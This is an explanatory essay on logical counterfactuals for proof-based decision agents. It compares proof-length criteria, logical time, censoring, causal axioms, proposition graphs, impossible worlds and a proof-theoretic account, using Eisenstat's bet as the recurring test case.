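Counterfactual induction still gives the wrong verdict on the example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Let S contain "A() = 1" and the axioms of PA needed to prove that the payoff U() is then 0. Adding "U() = 10" produces a contradiction, but S alone is consistent because PA does not refute "A() = 1". "U() = 10" is therefore worth 0, and "U() = 0" is worth 1. If the contradiction takes 50,000 symbols, the value of "U() = 10" is at most 0.05 once the prover has searched a million symbols without finding a contradiction from S, and at most 0.00005 after a billion. By the same reasoning, an explosion on the troll's bridge is worth 1 under the premise that the agent crosses.

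Adding Con(PA) to S changes the payoff computed for Eisenstat's bet to 10, as it did in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. But in his bet on a digit of π, losing still has a short disproof whatever the digit is, so its value is close to 0.

The market cannot correct these verdicts, because disproof lengths determine what its shares are worth. The proof that Eisenstat's bet pays nothing relies on backward inference, but the valuation depends only on the proof's length. In the version without Con(PA), a trader who recognised the backward step and paid 50 cents for a share of "U() = 10" would lose almost all of it.

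## Proof length as an order or a distance

One approach is to rate a statement by the length of its disproof. Other proposals arrange mathematical statements in an order, so that a supposition can affect only what comes later, or measure how far apart statements are.

### A proof of length k as an observation at time k

In one proposal, which Jack Gallagher discussed with Eisenstat and Daniel Satanove, a proof of length k counts as an observation at time k. The axioms come first, then statements with very short proofs, then those with longer ones. Influence runs only forwards in this *logical time*, so if we suppose that a theorem is false, we may revise the statements that come after it but not those that come before.

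This can give the intuitive answer for Eisenstat's bet. In PA+Con(PA), Con(PA) is an axiom, so it comes at the start. The statement "A() = 2" comes later, because its proof uses Gödel's second theorem to show that A's search fails. If we replace "A() = 2" with "A() = 1" and keep Con(PA), the code of U gives a payoff of 10. Eisenstat found this kind of approach sensible but thought it hard to turn into a general definition. The result again depends on the proof system, since PA alone never proves Con(PA), so Con(PA) has no place in PA's order.

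After a theorem is replaced with its negation, later steps can still derive a contradiction. From "A() = 1", one can still infer that A's search succeeded, and then that PA is inconsistent. The proposal prevents this by *censoring*. Let f(S) be the set of sentences that one step of inference yields from a set S. The censored version includes a sentence φ of f(S) only if ¬φ is not already in S. If we treat a sentence and its double negation as the same, "PA is inconsistent" is never added, because Con(PA) is already in the set.

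Censoring prevents explosion only if conflicting sentences arrive at different times. Suppose S contains p, q, p → r and q → ¬r. One step yields both r and ¬r, and neither is censored because neither was already in S. When the arrival times differ, censoring keeps the earlier sentence, even if it is only one step ahead. Garrabrant's criterion would leave such a close case undecided.

Earlier work on automated reasoning also considered when a theorem is proved. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* observes that most studies consider only the "final tray of conclusions", meaning whether a formula is a theorem, and not whether it is proved in a given number of steps. It calls the explosion of conclusions from a contradiction the "swamping problem".

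### Whether mathematics has such an order

Eisenstat doubted that an objective order exists. It seemed absurd to him that there could be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. One of the two may have a slightly shorter proof in a particular system, but nothing suggests that the other depends on it.

He did see some connection between how easy a statement is to prove, how few other facts it depends on, and how early it comes. LaVictoire's ratio was one attempt to use this connection. But Eisenstat's bet on a digit of π shows how easily it can fail, since a statement can be very hard to prove without depending on what the agent does.

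Satanove raised a related difficulty, which is that delaying every proof of a statement of the form a + b = c by one time step would probably give an order that works just as well. He thought the same of using any strictly increasing function of proof length. He also pointed out that ordering by length describes a reasoner that tries all short proofs before any long ones, whereas a reasoner with a more directed search would learn theorems in a different order. He therefore wanted logical time to describe how a particular agent learns theorems, not a property of mathematics.

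Eisenstat also objected to that version. In the transparent form of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see whether the large sum is in its box before choosing. To choose well, it may still have to consider what would be true if the contents were different. An order based on what the agent has yet to learn doesn't help with a fact it already knows. Eisenstat concluded that the agent should sometimes suppose the opposite of what it knows, which requires more than a list of its probabilities. He admitted that "objective" and "subjective" might not be the only options.

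Differences between proof systems cause problems even if everyone orders theorems by proof length. In *Logical Time*, Demski imagines a predictor that uses a stronger logic than the agent whose action it predicts and can find a short proof of what the agent will do. According to the agent's weaker logic, the predictor comes early, so the agent concludes that it cannot influence the prediction. Yet agents that act as if they controlled the prediction would do better. Time in this model has two dimensions, proof length and the strength of the logic, and an agent can be later than the predictor in one but earlier in the other.

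Demski suggests that logical induction merges the two dimensions, because a logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would prove. Early predictions can then be accurate, but can also be wrong. He offers logical time as an informal aid to thinking and is interested in a formal definition only as part of a theory of logical causality.

Whether any order of this kind could be right depends partly on whether counterfactual consequences ever form a loop. *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* describes a way to show that these consequences cannot come from a causal network without loops. It would be enough to find two sentences that are clearly counterfactual consequences of each other but lead to different counterfactual worlds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies, "the first copy cooperates" and "the second copy cooperates" seem to follow from each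 other, but they also seem to lead to the same world, so they are not obviously such a pair.

A loop-free network is easy to construct if it has to meet few other requirements. Eisenstat noted that one can put the statements in any order that starts with the agent's decision and draw an arrow from each statement to every later one. This works wherever proof-based agents work, but it fails on his own bet because it treats everything that provably follows from the action, including the supposed inconsistency of PA, as an effect of the action. He knew of no proposal that both defined a causal network of mathematical statements and handled some easy examples.

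### Three axioms from the theory of causality

Even without a network, one can check whether a definition of logical counterfactuals has the formal properties of causal ones. David Galles and Judea Pearl stated three axioms for causal counterfactuals in 1998. Write x ⇒ y for "y would follow from x":

1. **Effectiveness:** x ⇒ x.
2. **Composition:** if x ⇒ w, then x ⇒ y holds exactly when (x and w) ⇒ y holds.
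3. **Reversibility:** if (x and w) ⇒ y and (x and y) ⇒ w, then x ⇒ y.

A participant in the May 2015 workshop proposed these axioms as a sanity check, and later worked out the case where x ⇒ y means that PA proves x → y. Effectiveness and composition both hold in this case, as they do for the misleading implication in Eisenstat's bet.

Reversibility does not always hold. If we look only at truth values, not provability, it fails in one of the eight possible cases, where x is true and both y and w are false. The workshop participant derived the condition that PA proves "(x → y) or (x → w)" and presented it as necessary and sufficient for reversibility.

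The condition is sufficient. Together, the two premises of reversibility mean that PA proves y and w equivalent, given x. If PA also proves that x implies at least one of them, then it proves that x implies both, and therefore x → y.

The argument does not show that the condition is necessary. It treats "PA proves that A implies B" as equivalent to "if PA proves A, then PA proves B", but only the step from the first to the second is valid, because the second is automatically true whenever PA does not prove A. For example, let x be "0 = 0", w be Con(PA) and y be "0 = 1". Assuming PA proves only truths, it does not prove that Con(PA) implies 0 = 1, so one premise of reversibility is false and the axiom holds trivially. But the condition fails, because it requires PA to prove "0 = 1 or Con(PA)", which amounts to proving Con(PA). The condition is necessary only when both premises of reversibility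 are true.

Reversibility actually fails in Eisenstat's bet. Let x again be "0 = 0", y be "A() = 1" and w be "PA is inconsistent". PA proves that y and w are equivalent, so both premises of reversibility hold. The axiom then implies that A's acceptance of the bet follows from 0 = 0, but A refuses the bet.

It is good that reversibility fails in this example. Galles and Pearl consider systems of equations that have exactly one solution once the background conditions are fixed. If two values in such a system each produce the other, they must be the actual values. PA does not guarantee this, since A takes the bet in some models of PA and refuses it in others. A reader of the analysis made a similar point about causal loops with several stable states, and suggested that the failure of reversibility might be desirable. The workshop participant agreed that failing this axiom seemed less serious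 than failing the other two, and left open whether logical counterfactuals should satisfy it.

So reversibility, like the other two axioms, does not expose what is wrong with the verdict on the bet.

Composition is less secure when consequences are judged by proof length. Suppose that refuting x takes 10,000 symbols, and that x → w and "(x and w) → y" each have proofs of 3,000, less than half the refutation's length. Joining them proves x → y in about 6,000 symbols, more than half the refutation's length, and there may be no shorter proof. So w can be a legitimate consequence of x, and y of x and w together, while y does not clearly meet the standard as a consequence of x alone.

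### Proofs as walks

Donald Hobson's series *Logical Counterfactuals and Proposition graphs* starts from distance instead of order. Each statement is a point in an infinite graph. Two points have an edge between them if a single rewriting rule turns one statement into the other. Hobson's rules for propositional logic include these, where ⊤ stands for "true":

- α can become ¬¬α.
- "α and β" can become "β and α".
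- "not α, or α" can become ⊤.

Every rule also works in reverse. A proof is a walk through the graph from ⊤ to the theorem. "If p, then p" is shorthand for "not p, or p", which is one move from ⊤. Hobson's walk from ⊤ to "if α, then (if β, then α)" takes about a dozen moves.

Provably equivalent statements belong to the same connected part of the graph, and no path leads from one part to another. A consequence also corresponds to a path, because if s follows from p, then p is equivalent to "p and s", and a path connects the two.

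The second part of the series extends the method to numbers and quantifiers, and outlines an argument that every proof system whose proofs a computer can check has a graph of this kind. The third part defines when two theories are trivial variants of each other, to make the results less dependent on notation. One of Hobson's theories has symbols a and b, which act like adding 1 and subtracting 1. Another has symbols f, g and h, which act like adding 2, subtracting 3 and adding 5. We can translate between them symbol by symbol. For example, a becomes "f, f, g", since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.

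Hobson counts these two theories as equivalent, but their distances differ. Cancelling an a against a b takes one move in the first theory and four in Hobson's translation into the second. He therefore suggests looking at all equivalent theories and giving the simpler ones more weight. He hoped this would lead to counterfactuals based on something like proof length, but with statements that can be partly true. The series ends before defining these counterfactuals, so it does not assign a value to any of them.

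A distance of this kind would also be the same in both directions. Every rule is reversible, so a walk from one statement to another is as long as the walk back. In Eisenstat's bet, the distance between "A returns 1" and "A's search succeeds" therefore cannot show by itself that the action depends on the search and not the other way round.

### Cutting every path

A later attempt applies graph surgery, the method of cutting arrows in a causal diagram, to Hobson's graph. In a graph of statements, changing a single point achieves very little, because the old proofs can go around it, for instance through its double negation. The attempt therefore changes a whole set of statements at once:

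1. Choose a statement e whose truth under the supposition is in question.
2. Choose a set C of statements, not including e, such that every proof of e passes through at least one of them. C must contain no unnecessary members.
3. For each member of C, decide whether to suppose it or its negation.
4. Disable the inferences that lead to members of C, or to their negations, from statements that have proofs avoiding C. Then add the chosen suppositions as new starting points.
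5. If a path now leads to e and none leads to a contradiction, e would follow. If a path leads to ¬e, then ¬e would follow.

The value is either yes or no, and it depends on which points are connected, not on how far apart they are. Proof length appears only in the motivation. When people suppose something false, the path from the supposition to a consequence may be shorter than the path from the axioms to the truth about that consequence. A reasoner with limited time then finds the first path and misses the second. The cut removes the second path, so the reasoner won't find it even with more time.

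The definition applies to sets of suppositions, whereas the original question concerned single statements such as "8,051 is prime". The attempt ends without a rule for choosing C and the suppositions. This choice matters because someone can show that 83 divides 8,051 by multiplying, by long division or by countless less direct methods. C must block all of them, and different ways of blocking them could leave different facts in place.

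Another sketch avoids the difficulty by including only what an agent explicitly knows. An agent that has not tried to factorise 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 11,613, which is three times as large, is not. The inference does not conflict with anything else the agent knows. If the agent later finds that 3,871 = 7 × 553, the supposition is no longer valid and the agent disconnects it from the rest of its knowledge. On this view, anyone who has multiplied 83 by 97 cannot validly suppose that 8,051 is prime, although they can still say sensible things about what would follow if it were. Eisenstat's objection applies here too, because the sketch rules out supposing the opposite of what an agent already knows.

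### Worlds whose contradictions are hard to find

Philosophers have used the number of steps in a proof to sort impossible worlds, usually to describe people who do not know everything that follows from their beliefs. Someone may reasonably treat a false mathematical statement as possible if its refutation is long, but not if it obviously contradicts itself. Mark Jago therefore admits impossible worlds whose contradictions take many steps of reasoning to find, and excludes those that are obviously impossible. He treats the boundary between the two as vague.

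For counterfactuals, such a ranking could provide the measure of nearness that the theory of impossible worlds lacks. The nearest worlds where 8,051 is prime would be those whose contradictions are hardest to find. Whatever is true in all of those worlds would follow from supposing that 8,051 is prime.

Jens Christian Bjerring proved in 2013 that worlds of this kind cannot exist under certain standard conditions. One of these is that a world settles every statement, making either it or its negation true. The central idea fits in a few steps:

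1. Take a world that settles every statement and contains the axioms of arithmetic and "8,051 is prime".
2. Go through a refutation of "8,051 is prime" line by line. The axioms at the beginning are true in this world. The last line, "8,051 is not prime", is not, unless the world contains an open contradiction.
3. So there is a first line that is not true in the world. Since the world settles every statement, the negation of that line is true there.
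4. That line follows by a single rule from earlier lines, all of which are true in the world.
5. The world therefore contains the premises of a one-step inference together with the negation of its conclusion.

This contradiction is easy to find however long the refutation is. A refutation with a billion lines only has more places where the contradiction could occur. So if we exclude worlds with obvious contradictions, the only remaining worlds that settle all statements are the logically possible ones.

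The same reasoning applies to censoring. Any method that settles every statement and keeps a refutable supposition must break some rule of inference in a single step. Censoring breaks one where a later sentence conflicts with an earlier one.

The argument does not apply to worlds that leave some statements unsettled. A world could contain "8,051 is prime" and "83 does not divide 8,051" without containing any statement about 83 × 97. But we then have to decide which statements to include. If we include only those that follow from the supposition in a few steps, we are close to Garrabrant's criterion again. Eisenstat's bet would be as much of a problem, because the argument that it pays nothing is short enough to include.

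### The structure of a derivation

*On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) explains counterfactuals by the form, rather than the length, of the derivations that lead from a supposition to its consequences. It does not use possible or impossible worlds. The paper extends Więckowski's *Counterfactual Assumptions and Counterfactual Implications*, which treats simple sentences of the forms "if A were the case, B would be" and "since A is the case, B is".

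The 2025 account has two layers. The first, a *reference proof system*, determines what counts as a fact. It gives each formula one of three statuses, which Więckowski calls factual, counterfactual and independent. The second, built on the first, contains the rules for reasoning from assumptions. A formula's status determines how one may assume it and what one may then do with it. Assuming a counterfactual formula is therefore a different step from assuming a factual one, whereas ordinary logic has only one kind of assumption.

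These rules are partly meant to handle inferences that are valid for material implication but seem wrong for counterfactuals. In a standard example, if J. Edgar Hoover had been born a Russian, he would have been a Communist, and if he had been a Communist, he would have been a traitor. It does not seem to follow that if he had been born a Russian, he would have been a traitor. The proof-length criterion can also block such a chain, but only when the combined proof becomes too long, and both steps about Hoover are short.

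Więckowski's main results include *normalization*, which means that one can make any derivation in the system direct by removing its detours. Like removing the cut rule, this can make a proof enormously longer. So an account that relies on the direct form of a derivation cannot also treat the length of the shortest proof as what matters.

In Eisenstat's bet, an approach based on structure has a clear advantage because its rules of inference could in principle treat the forward step from the action to the payoff differently from the backward step from the action to the search, even when their proofs are about the same length. To do so, the rules would need to reflect that the action depends on the search. Więckowski's statuses record whether a formula is a fact, which is different from recording which facts it depends on.
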